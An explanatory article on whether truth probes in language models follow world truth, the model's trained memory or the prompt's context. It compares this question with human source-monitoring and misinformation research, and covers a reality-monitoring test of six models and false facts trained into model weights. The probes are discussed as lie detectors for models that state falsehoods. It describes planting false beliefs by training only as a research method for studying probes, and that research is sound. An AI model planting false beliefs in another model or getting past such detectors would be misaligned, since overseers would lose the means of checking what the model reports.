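# Whether truth probes in language models track the world, the model's memory or the supplied context

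## Truth probes and the three things they may follow

A truth probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that labels statements true or false based on the internal activity of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Researchers fit the probe on statements they already know to be true or false, then apply it to new ones. They hope it can serve as a kind of lie detector. A language model can write a false sentence even though it answers the same question correctly when it is worded differently, and a probe might reveal the discrepancy when the text does not.

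Truth probes often score very well, but they may be following any of three things. A probe may track whether a statement is true in the world, whether it agrees with what the model stored during training, correct or not, or whether it agrees with something in the prompt, such as a retrieved document or the user's own claim. People face a similar problem when a sentence feels familiar and they have to work out where they met it, which psychologists study as source monitoring. The difference matters for lie detection because a probe that follows the prompt will rate a user's false claim as true just when the model is going along with it.

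### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then outputs a probability for each possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which the model should assign a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

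Each layer performs two operations. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network works on each token's vector separately. Each operation adds its result to the vector already there, and the running sum at each token position, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. Its values for a particular prompt are called activations. There are typically thousands of them at each position and layer, so one can picture an activation vector as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions.

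Training sets a model's weights, which then stay fixed and hold whatever the model retains from its training text. The model computes its activations anew for each prompt, from both the weights and the prompt, so the input to a probe on activations mixes information from both.

A truth probe's accuracy depends on which token and which layer it reads. Attention runs only forward, so in "The earth is round." the vector above "The" holds nothing about roundness, while the vector above the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. They ran the model on a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto being in Canada and saved the activations. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in the saved activations one at a time, and recorded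 how far the model's output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps above the city name moved it. So did swaps above the end of the statement and its full stop, which is where they took the inputs for their probes. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers.

### Building a truth probe

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in image recognition, and Azaria and Mitchell applied them to truthfulness in language models in 2023.

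Marks and Tegmark, for example, trained truth probes on datasets of short statements. Each dataset follows a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", or a comparison like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". For each large city on their list, they wrote one true and one false statement. They chose the false countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they adapted three collections from earlier work, the largest with 31,960 statements. Another dataset, *likely*, consists of machine-written text fragments rather than factual statements, each ending in either the most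 probable next token or the hundredth most probable.

Write x for the activation vector of a statement, after subtracting the average over the dataset. The difference-of-means probe (Marks and Tegmark's name for it is the mass-mean probe) needs only the average vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

The vector θ points from the false cluster to the true one and is the truth direction. The product θᵀx measures how far x lies along it, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes that number into the range between 0 and 1. The logistic probe has the same form but finds θ by optimisation. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, it takes the θ that maximises

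Σ [ y log σ(θᵀx) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θᵀx)) ],

in other words the direction that makes the known labels most probable.

The two probes often classify about equally well while pointing in different directions, because logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features that vary in the data. Marks and Tegmark tested which direction affects the model's output more. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict shifted, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence in TRUE as for a true statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes fitted on statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

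The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. This is useful because such shifts are common. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe fitted on plain text to statements in a chat format and found that the offset changed but the direction held.

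*Social Priors* (2026) uses this recipe. Its probe is a single direction, fitted once on Qwen3-32B at layer 49 and the last token of the bare statement, then frozen. On 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models, it reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00, with a median of 0.96. This is very good, but the probe is a weaker detector than the AUROC suggests. At a threshold that passes only 1% of false statements, the median share of true statements it recognised was 50%.

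These probes all need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, devised one that does not. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). One version must be true and the other false, though the method has no information about which. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and does likewise for "No", in order to remove the trivial difference between the two words. Then it fits a linear probe that minimises, on average over the pairs,

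[ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalises assigning 0.5 to both. Neither term involves truth, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction is "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a logistic probe trained on labels.

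### Three labels for one statement

Any statement put to a model can carry three labels, each +1 or −1:

- W is +1 if the statement is true in the world.
- M is +1 if the model's memory endorses it. Researchers usually estimate M by querying the model with no other material in the prompt.
- C is +1 if the supplied context endorses it and −1 if the context contradicts it. Where the prompt contains nothing on the matter, C is absent, and one can write 0.

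One example is the statement "The capital of Kazakhstan is called Nur-Sultan." The city had that name from 2019 to 2022 and is now Astana again, so W is −1. For a model whose training text stops in 2021, M is +1. C is −1 if the prompt includes a news report on the change back to Astana, and +1 if it includes an old travel guide that calls the city Nur-Sultan.

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the prompt, so the state of the world (W) can affect a probe's score only through M or C. How well a probe tracks W therefore depends on which of those two labels it follows and how often that label matches W.

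The usual training set cannot settle this. Marks and Tegmark limited their main datasets to uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to know, because they wanted to study how a model represents truth, not how much it knows. For such statements, W almost always equals M. No passage or conversation precedes them, so C is absent. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that, without context, any difference between the activations of a claim and its denial must come from training. A probe fitted to W on these data is also fitted just as much to M, and the data do not constrain how it will behave once a context appears. Testing on held-out statements of the same kind does not help, because W and M almost always match there too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a training set-up in which two candidate labels coincide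 exactly.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, for illustration only. Suppose that a probe's score is

s = a·M + b·C,

where a and b express how strongly memory and context push the activation along the probe's direction. Probe A has a = 3 and b = 1. Probe B has a = 1 and b = 3. The model's memory is correct on every item, so W = M.

| Statement | M | C | Score, probe A | Score, probe B |
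|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, no context | +1 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| False, no context | −1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| True, context agrees | +1 | +1 | +4 | +4 |
| False, context also rejects it | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| True, context denies it | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| False, context asserts it | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |

On the first four rows, both probes score every true statement above every false one, for an AUROC of 1. They give identical scores where the context agrees with memory. On the last two rows, which are knowledge conflicts, probe A still has an AUROC of 1, but probe B has an AUROC of 0. The AUROC on these rows depends only on whether a or b is larger. If they are equal, every conflict item scores zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

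Probe B's AUROC of 0 on the conflict items becomes a perfect 1 when the probe is scored against C instead of W, so it carries as much information as probe A, but about C. An AUROC of 0.5 is harder to interpret, since it can mean that the direction has stopped carrying information or that two strong influences cancel.

When there is no context and the memory is wrong, so that M = −W, both probes rank the statements perfectly when scored against memory and therefore in reverse when scored against the world. A reader could not have predicted this from the first six rows.

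### Early objections and the replies

Critics saw the difficulty early, though they described it in other terms. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes on the last layer classified 82.6 percent of plain scientific facts correctly but only 40.8 percent of negated ones, which is worse than chance. After they added the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6 percent.

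Better data might fix the problem with negation, but their conceptual objection is harder to resolve. Fitting a probe requires sentences that the model is in a position to know and that researchers can label without dispute. This excludes contested claims. Among the remaining sentences, truth coincides or nearly coincides with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, being accepted by the scientific community, or being believed by a particular person. If a few labels are wrong, a probe for common belief may even outscore a probe for truth. In the notation above, common belief is close to M, because a model trained on human text stores what people often write. One person's belief becomes C when the prompt reports it.

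Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. Someone who makes money by betting against an uncle's reliably bad stock tips uses the uncle's information without sharing his opinions. Likewise, a probe may extract information from the activations that does not function as a belief in the model's own processing. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

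In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) show that a CCS probe can reach the best possible loss by following any yes-no property of the questions. If h is such a property, the probe can set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two values add up to one and one of them is zero, so both penalties vanish. Which property CCS finds therefore depends on what happens to be prominent in the activations. They tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by appending "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50 percent for all the unsupervised methods, and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

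Their second experiment was closer to real use. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the item in question, but earlier examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's answer on company items, though the other unsupervised methods mostly did not. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the second experiment might only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" occurred twice in the prompt, without representing anyone's opinion, but the score followed C in either case.

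Burns and colleagues had reported a result that seems to point the other way. When they put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS held steady (82.1 percent without them, 83.8 with them). I would not rely heavily on this result, if only because of the scoring rule.

Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever of the two possible signs gave the better result. A probe that followed the misleading pattern perfectly, and so reversed the truth on every question, would therefore have scored the same as one that followed the truth.

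Farquhar and colleagues doubt the reply that a model contains only a few truth-like features, which one could list to pick out the model's own knowledge. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent under negation as knowledge is. As a technical fix, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises activations within clusters to remove a prominent distraction before the search begins. This works better for an inserted word such as "Banana" than for a stated opinion such as Alice's.

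Probes trained with labels have done better. The logistic probe that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison worked well in all their experiments. But Alice's opinions were random, so they conflicted with about half the labels in that training set, and a probe that followed Alice would have fit the labels poorly. Training sets of bare statements don't contain such conflicts.

Researchers have largely answered the critics' objection about negation. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improves transfer, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the earlier failures at the end of 2024. True and false statements separate along two directions, one that is the same for plain and negated sentences and one that flips with negation, so a probe fitted only on plain sentences picks up a blend of both. The probe in *Social Priors*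 uses the shared direction and has an AUROC of 1.0 within plain statements and within negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark also ruled out the simpler explanation that probes measure how probable a text is. Among their negated translations, truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text correlate at −0.89, because adding "not" to a familiar translation makes the statement false, though its wording can remain probable. Probes fitted on the *likely* set do worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

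Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on more varied data. When fitted only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe scored 82.3 percent there and 54.4 percent on other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70 percent. However, "correct" means different things across these datasets. In a closed-book quiz, a correct answer is true in the world, while in a task that turns a table of attributes into a sentence, a correct answer matches the table in the prompt. Training on the first kind of item favors a probe that follows M, and training on the second favors one that follows C. As long as M and C never conflict, a direction that blends them will work for both.

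Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall, and that they are sensitive to the layer chosen and to whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) examined 16 models and found that common probing methods give no reliable direction that transfers. They also found that the models carry a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false.

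None of these replies separates W from M. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* still lists coherence and likelihood among the things its probes may track. More labels of the usual kind would not separate the two, because they record what researchers know. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows.

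## Source monitoring in people and in language models

Psychologists cannot directly label what a person knows either. They have to infer it from the person's answers, and someone who repeats a false suggestion may have lost the true memory, distrust it, or never have had it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have developed tests that help tell these cases apart, and several have counterparts for truth probes.

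### Memories without labels

According to the source-monitoring framework, memories have no tag recording where they came from, so people infer the source when they remember, using features of the memory itself. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison et al., 2017) lists contextual details such as time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own reasoning or imagining. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it came from radio rather than television.

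Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published the first version of this idea in 1981, in a paper called *Reality Monitoring*, which dealt only with how people tell perceived events from imagined ones. Johnson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that psychologists had come to think people understand and remember events by building a model of the situation from general knowledge, which risks adding details that were never there. The work grew out of her wondering what normally keeps this process from ending in pure fabrication.

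Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of perceived events contain, on average, more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. They suggested that people judge a memory's source either by weighing these features or by comparing the memory with earlier ones of a similar character. Weighing features has the same form as a linear probe and fails in the same way, when an item has features typical of the other class. For instance, people who hear some words from a speaker and imagine others more often mistake the imagined words for heard ones if they imagined them in the speaker's voice.

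False suggestions can produce memories that sound real. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, cite a witness who described a nonexistent tape recorder as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna". But they also found differences of the kind Johnson and Raye predicted between descriptions from people who had seen an object and people who had only read about it. Those who had only read about it used more hedges, mentioned their own thinking more often and gave fewer sensory details. Their descriptions still contained some information about the source of the memory, even though they had reported seeing the object.

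Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, extended the framework to sources of every kind and applied it to eyewitness testimony, cryptomnesia (taking someone else's idea for one's own) and the mixing of fiction into factual knowledge. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* includes among everyday errors telling a joke to the person one heard it from. The teller remembers the joke but has forgotten who told it. When experimenters force people to answer quickly, people can recognise an item as old before they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it.

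### Does a false suggestion replace the original memory?

Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues developed the standard misinformation experiment in the 1970s. *The Fate of Memory* (Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar, 1985) gives an example in which participants see slides that include a man with a hammer. They then read a text about the event, which mentions a screwdriver for the misled group and only a tool for the control group. When participants have to choose between "hammer" and "screwdriver", the misled group chooses the hammer much less often than the control group. One explanation is that the screwdriver has overwritten the hammer in memory.

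Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) list several other ways people can arrive at the same wrong answer on the test. Some may remember both tools but trust the experimenter's text more than their own memory. Others may remember the screwdriver and wrongly think they saw it in the slides. For some, the text may have changed the earlier memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) mention people who remember neither tool and give that answer by guessing.

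In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test would show a misinformation effect even if the text harmed nobody's memory. For example, suppose that half of the participants in each group remember the hammer. In the control group, the other half guess between the two tools and are right half the time, so the group scores 50 + 25 = 75 percent. In the misled group, suppose that half of those who don't remember the hammer remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. Only the remaining quarter of the group guesses, so the score is 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 percent. This is 12.5 points below the control group, without any loss of memory. The score would drop further if some of the people who remember both tools deferred to the text.

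Their modified test leaves out the suggested item, so participants choose between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench. Remembering the screwdriver does not help, so anyone who does not remember the hammer has to guess, whether or not they were misled. If the suggestion does not affect the original memory, both groups should get the same score. If it erases the memory completely, the misled group's score should drop to 50 percent.

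McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments using slides of a maintenance man stealing from an office. Each participant received misleading information about some of the critical objects and neutral information about the others, which served as controls. On the standard test, accuracy was 72 percent for control items and 37 percent for misled items, so the suggestions worked. On the modified test, accuracy was 75 percent for control items and 72 percent for misled items. They concluded that there was no need to assume that misleading information damaged either the stored memory or people's access to it.

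This result rules out wholesale overwriting but not a smaller loss. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar replied that the modified test is not sensitive enough to detect slight impairments, and the arithmetic supports this. If people who don't remember the object guess at random, a score of 75 percent means that 50 percent of participants remember it, and a score of 72 percent means that 44 percent do. A three-point gap could therefore mean that the suggestion erased about one memory in eight. They also raised the possibility of blended memories, which contain features of both the original object and the suggested one. Someone with a blended memory of a hammer and a screwdriver might still reject the wrench and so appear to have an intact memory.

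Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, changed the test again, asking for a yes or no instead of a choice between two objects. A participant could now accept both the hammer and the screwdriver. Loftus and Hoffman agreed that McCloskey and Zaragoza were right to separate accepting a suggestion from memory impairment, and thought that acceptance plays the major role in typical misinformation experiments, impairment some role, and pure guessing little. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. When a person reports the suggestion, the original memory is usually still there.

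### Familiarity and source as separate grounds for belief

The misinformation experiments test people's memory of what they saw, whereas Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci (1992), in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, asked people whether general statements were true. Participants first learned that some people told the truth and others lied, and then received statements attributed to those people. Later they rated how true these statements and some new ones were.

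Participants rated the liars' statements as less true than the honest speakers' statements, but truer than new ones. Begg and colleagues attributed this to two separate influences. A statement that people have met before feels familiar, and familiarity automatically makes it seem truer. Remembering who said it is a deliberate process that can override this feeling. When people can't remember the speaker, only the familiarity remains, so a liar's statement seems truer than a new one.

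*Reading is believing* reports a similar pattern for written sources. Students judged statements more valid after reading them several times. This happened with both reliable and unreliable sources, whether students learned about the reliability before or after reading. Repetition helped them remember the sources, but a source's reliability did not affect how well they remembered it.

The effect of familiarity is not fixed, however. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* finds that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret this ease. They can stop treating it as a sign of truth when it is no longer a good one in the experiment.

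### Separating memory from guessing

People can often work out a source without remembering it. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such inferences are often correct, so a count of correct answers can overstate how much people remember.

Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, devised a way to estimate the two separately. It applies to experiments in which people study items from two sources, A and B, and then sort a mixture of old and new items into "A", "B" and "new". Each answer is the end point of a chain of steps:

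- The person detects an old item as old with probability D.
- For a detected item, the person knows the source with probability d.
- If the item is detected but its source is unknown, the person guesses "A" with probability a.
- If nothing is detected, the person guesses that the item is old with probability b, and then guesses "A" with probability g.

Multiplying along each chain and adding up the chains that end in the same answer gives, among others,

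P("A" for an A item) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

P("B" for a B item) = Dd + D(1 − d)(1 − a) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

P("new" for an A or B item) = (1 − D)(1 − b)

P("new" for a new item) = 1 − b.

Only the first term in each of the first two equations reflects knowledge of the source. The rest is guessing. (In the full model, D and d can differ between the sources. That makes seven unknowns, while the data supply only six independent proportions, so researchers have to set some of the parameters equal.)

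In this example, A is words that someone else supplied and B is words that the person generated, with D = 0.8, d = 0.5, b = 0.2 and a = g. If guessing is unbiased (a = 0.5), people correctly identify the source of 62 percent of both supplied and generated words. If they guess "supplied" nine times out of ten (a = 0.9), they are correct for 79.6 percent of supplied words and 44.4 percent of generated ones. They now appear to remember supplied words far better than generated ones, although D and d have not changed.

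With the new items, we can calculate the parameters from the scores. People call 80 percent of the new items "new", so b = 0.2. They call 16 percent of the old items "new", so (1 − D) × 0.8 = 0.16 and D = 0.8. They call 18 percent of the new items "supplied", so bg = 0.18 and g = 0.9. Putting these values and a = g into the first equation gives d = 0.5.

In *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring*, Riefer, Hu and Batchelder show that several response biases can interact and confound the results of source-monitoring experiments. One of their examples is research on the generation effect, people's tendency to remember words better when they produced them than when they read them.

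The model assumes thresholds, so a person either detects an item or has no information about it. Kinchla criticized the model from the standpoint of signal-detection theory, which treats evidence as a matter of degree. *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, by the model's developers, replies that most of the criticism rests on simple yes-no recognition and that source monitoring is more complicated. The signal-detection view fits truth probes more naturally, because a probe scores every statement on a continuous scale. Both approaches still separate a person's ability to discriminate from their tendency to give certain answers.

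### A reality-monitoring test for six language models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families a test based on a human experiment. In half the trials, the model received two related words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to come up with a second. It then had to classify the second word as external (supplied) or internal (self-generated) and rate its confidence. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the best current models.

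In the first experiment, the models were asked about a word's source within the same trial, and every model identified every self-generated word correctly. This is limited evidence of source monitoring, because the word was still in view and the models tended to answer "internal" anyway. A model that always answered "internal" would also have scored 100 percent on the self-generated words.

Scores for supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, got 94.4 percent right when it did the whole trial in one turn and 100 percent when the steps came in separate turns. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma got only 47.9 percent right with separate turns.

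Copying errors caused some of the mistakes on supplied words. In single-turn trials, the small Gemma failed to reproduce the supplied word 63.2 percent of the time. If a model writes its own word instead and then answers "internal", the scoring marks it wrong, although the answer correctly describes the word it wrote. But copying errors don't explain all the mistakes. With separate turns, the same model's copying errors fell to 10.4 percent, and even when it copied the word correctly, it identified the source only 53.5 percent of the time.

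The second experiment added a delay. The model worked through a block of 10 or 20 word pairs, then answered questions about their sources later in the same conversation. Mean accuracy was now 66.4 percent for supplied words and 47.6 percent for self-generated ones. In half of the conversations, the model received feedback after each answer on whether it was correct.

| Condition in the second experiment | Supplied words | Self-generated words |
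|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Feedback closed the gap but did not improve overall accuracy. Supplied and self-generated words were equal in number, so the models were right about 57 percent of the time in both rows.

Batchelder and Riefer's model helps to interpret this. The test had no new words and only two possible answers, so detection drops out and the equations reduce to

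accuracy for supplied words = d + (1 − d)a

accuracy for self-generated words = d + (1 − d)(1 − a).

Adding them shows that d is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, which is 0.15 without feedback and 0.13 with it. The tendency to guess "external", a, falls from 0.72 to 0.50. On average, feedback therefore changed how the models guessed, not how well they could identify the source. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as a sign that feedback recalibrated judgements about self-generated words and did more than shift a response criterion. The averages give little support for that interpretation, though results differed widely between models.

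Ranjan and colleagues measured those differences with d′ ("d-prime"), the signal-detection measure of how well someone can tell two classes apart. They counted "internal" answers to self-generated words as hits and "internal" answers to supplied words as false alarms. With z for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

A d′ of 0 means the answers contain no information about the source. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. One version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma labeled every self-generated word as external in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 on the shorter lists, rising to 2.28 with feedback.

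The small Gemma, by contrast, had a d′ of −0.95 with feedback on the shorter lists, which means it labelled self-generated words external and supplied words internal more often than the reverse. Its answers still carried information about the source but were reversed, like those of a probe with an AUROC below 0.5. Its accuracy alone might have suggested that it couldn't distinguish the two sources.

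The models' stated confidence did not help identify their errors. After the delay, average confidence in right and wrong answers within the same conversation differed by only 0.001 points on a scale from 1 to 6. For Llama 3.3 with feedback on the shorter lists, a correct answer had only a 34 percent chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, although the model's accuracy had improved.

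People doing similar word-pair tasks score well above chance but far from perfectly. They also tend to mistake imagined words for supplied ones, as the models did without feedback. Ranjan and colleagues see their results as consistent with the source-monitoring framework, because supplied words had the advantage when the model had to answer after a delay.

The comparison with human memory is weak, though. A person who takes a delayed test has only a memory with no source label, whereas a language model reads the whole conversation again, including the labels that mark which turns came from the user and which from the model. The delay adds text to the conversation but doesn't remove those labels. A model that gets the source wrong under these conditions has failed to find or use information in its context, which is more like misreading a transcript than forgetting who said something.

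Some of the text may have been missing. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own computer, and left the maximum context length at its default. If a conversation grew longer than that, the earliest word pairs would have been cut off and the model could only have guessed about them.

The experiment also leaves the main question about truth probes open. A self-generated word comes from the model's memory, but by the time of the test it is part of the supplied context, like the user's words. The models therefore had to distinguish two sources within C (what the prompt supplies) rather than separate C from M (what the model stored in training). What a model learned in training is closer to the human case, because the model's weights contain no turn markers to show which text a fact came from.

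### Applying the human tests to truth probes

Begg's experiment suggests testing a probe on statements whose truth and source vary independently. If every false statement in the test set comes from a user and every true one from the model's memory, a probe that detects users' statements will look like a perfect truth probe. The set needs true and false statements from each source, and the prompt should describe some of the sources as unreliable. If a probe's score rises as much for a known liar's claim as for an honest speaker's, the probe is detecting that the claim was mentioned, not that it was endorsed.

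Computing AUROC separately for each source also helps. Suppose that a probe gives true statements +1 and false ones −1, and that a mention in the prompt adds 3 to either. Mentioned statements then score +4 or +2, and unmentioned ones +1 or −1. Within each group, the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, for an AUROC of 1. With the groups pooled in equal numbers, the AUROC falls to 0.75, because the unmentioned true statements rank below the mentioned false ones. This drop comes entirely from the shift in scores, much as response bias shifted the accuracies in the word-pair test, though it could be mistaken for a partial loss of information about truth.

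McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test also has a direct counterpart for truth probes. In the standard misinformation test, a prompt asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the probe scores both this claim and the correct one about Canberra. If the claim about Sydney scores higher, the result does not show whether the model's own knowledge still affects the activations. The modified test instead compares Canberra with a false answer that the prompt never mentioned, such as Melbourne. If, across many such items, the correct answer still scores higher by about as much as it does without the false claim in the prompt, the model's memory is still contributing to the score.

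Loftus's objection applies here too, so such a test needs enough items to detect a small loss. If Canberra no longer scores higher, the activations may still contain the information in a form that this probe doesn't pick up. A second probe fitted to the same activations could reveal it.

In one respect, the question of overwriting is easier to settle for a model than for a person. A prompt does not change the model's weights, so a false passage in the prompt cannot erase what the model has stored in them.

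## False facts trained into the weights

Training a model on false facts can help show whether a truth probe tracks the world or the model's memory. When the prompt contains only a bare statement, the probe's only source of information about the world is the model's memory, so tracking one or the other would produce different scores only where that memory is wrong. Training can create such an error because, unlike a prompt, it changes the weights. Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of documents that say cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then prompt it with only the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. The claim is still false and only the model's memory has changed, so if the probe now scores the claim as true, it is tracking memory.

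### Why a model would separate true from false

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why its activations should distinguish true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

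They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. The annotators marked only 2.1 percent of the events as certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

Their main evidence comes from artificial data. Each training example is a sequence x y x′ y′ of two subject-attribute pairs, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The two pairs are related only by whether they are true.

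A model that has memorised all the pairs but ignores the first half should give the correct y′ a probability of about ρ. If it uses the first half, it can be certain after a true pair and spread its probability over all the attributes after a false one. When there are many attributes, this lowers the average prediction loss by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The gain is one bit per example at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value in most of their experiments.

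In these data, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject. If "Rome" usually followed "the capital of France", Rome would count as the true answer. The model can only learn to separate statements that fit its memory from statements that don't.

### How the one-layer model works

The simplest version has a single layer, and attention gives equal weight to every token so far. During training, the layer learns to process subjects and attributes in opposite ways. For a subject, it adds the attribute stored for that subject and subtracts the subject itself. For an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute. After both tokens, the sum is

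r(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y),

where e stands for input vectors, u for the output vectors that determine the next prediction, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject to which y belongs. The four coefficients are positive.

If all the coefficients are 1, all the terms cancel when "Paris" follows "the capital of France". When "Rome" follows instead, four terms remain: the capital of Italy minus the capital of France, plus Paris minus Rome. The remainder has a squared length of 4.

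The next step, normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length, which turns this difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. Besides the remainder, the vector at y contains the token's own embedding and a position vector, each of length 1. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves the remainder and reduces its squared length to 1. The whole vector's squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. After rescaling, the position component is 1/√2 = 0.71 for a true pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 for a false one. Since the position vector is the same in every example, a linear probe can use this component to tell the two apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could do so at this token.

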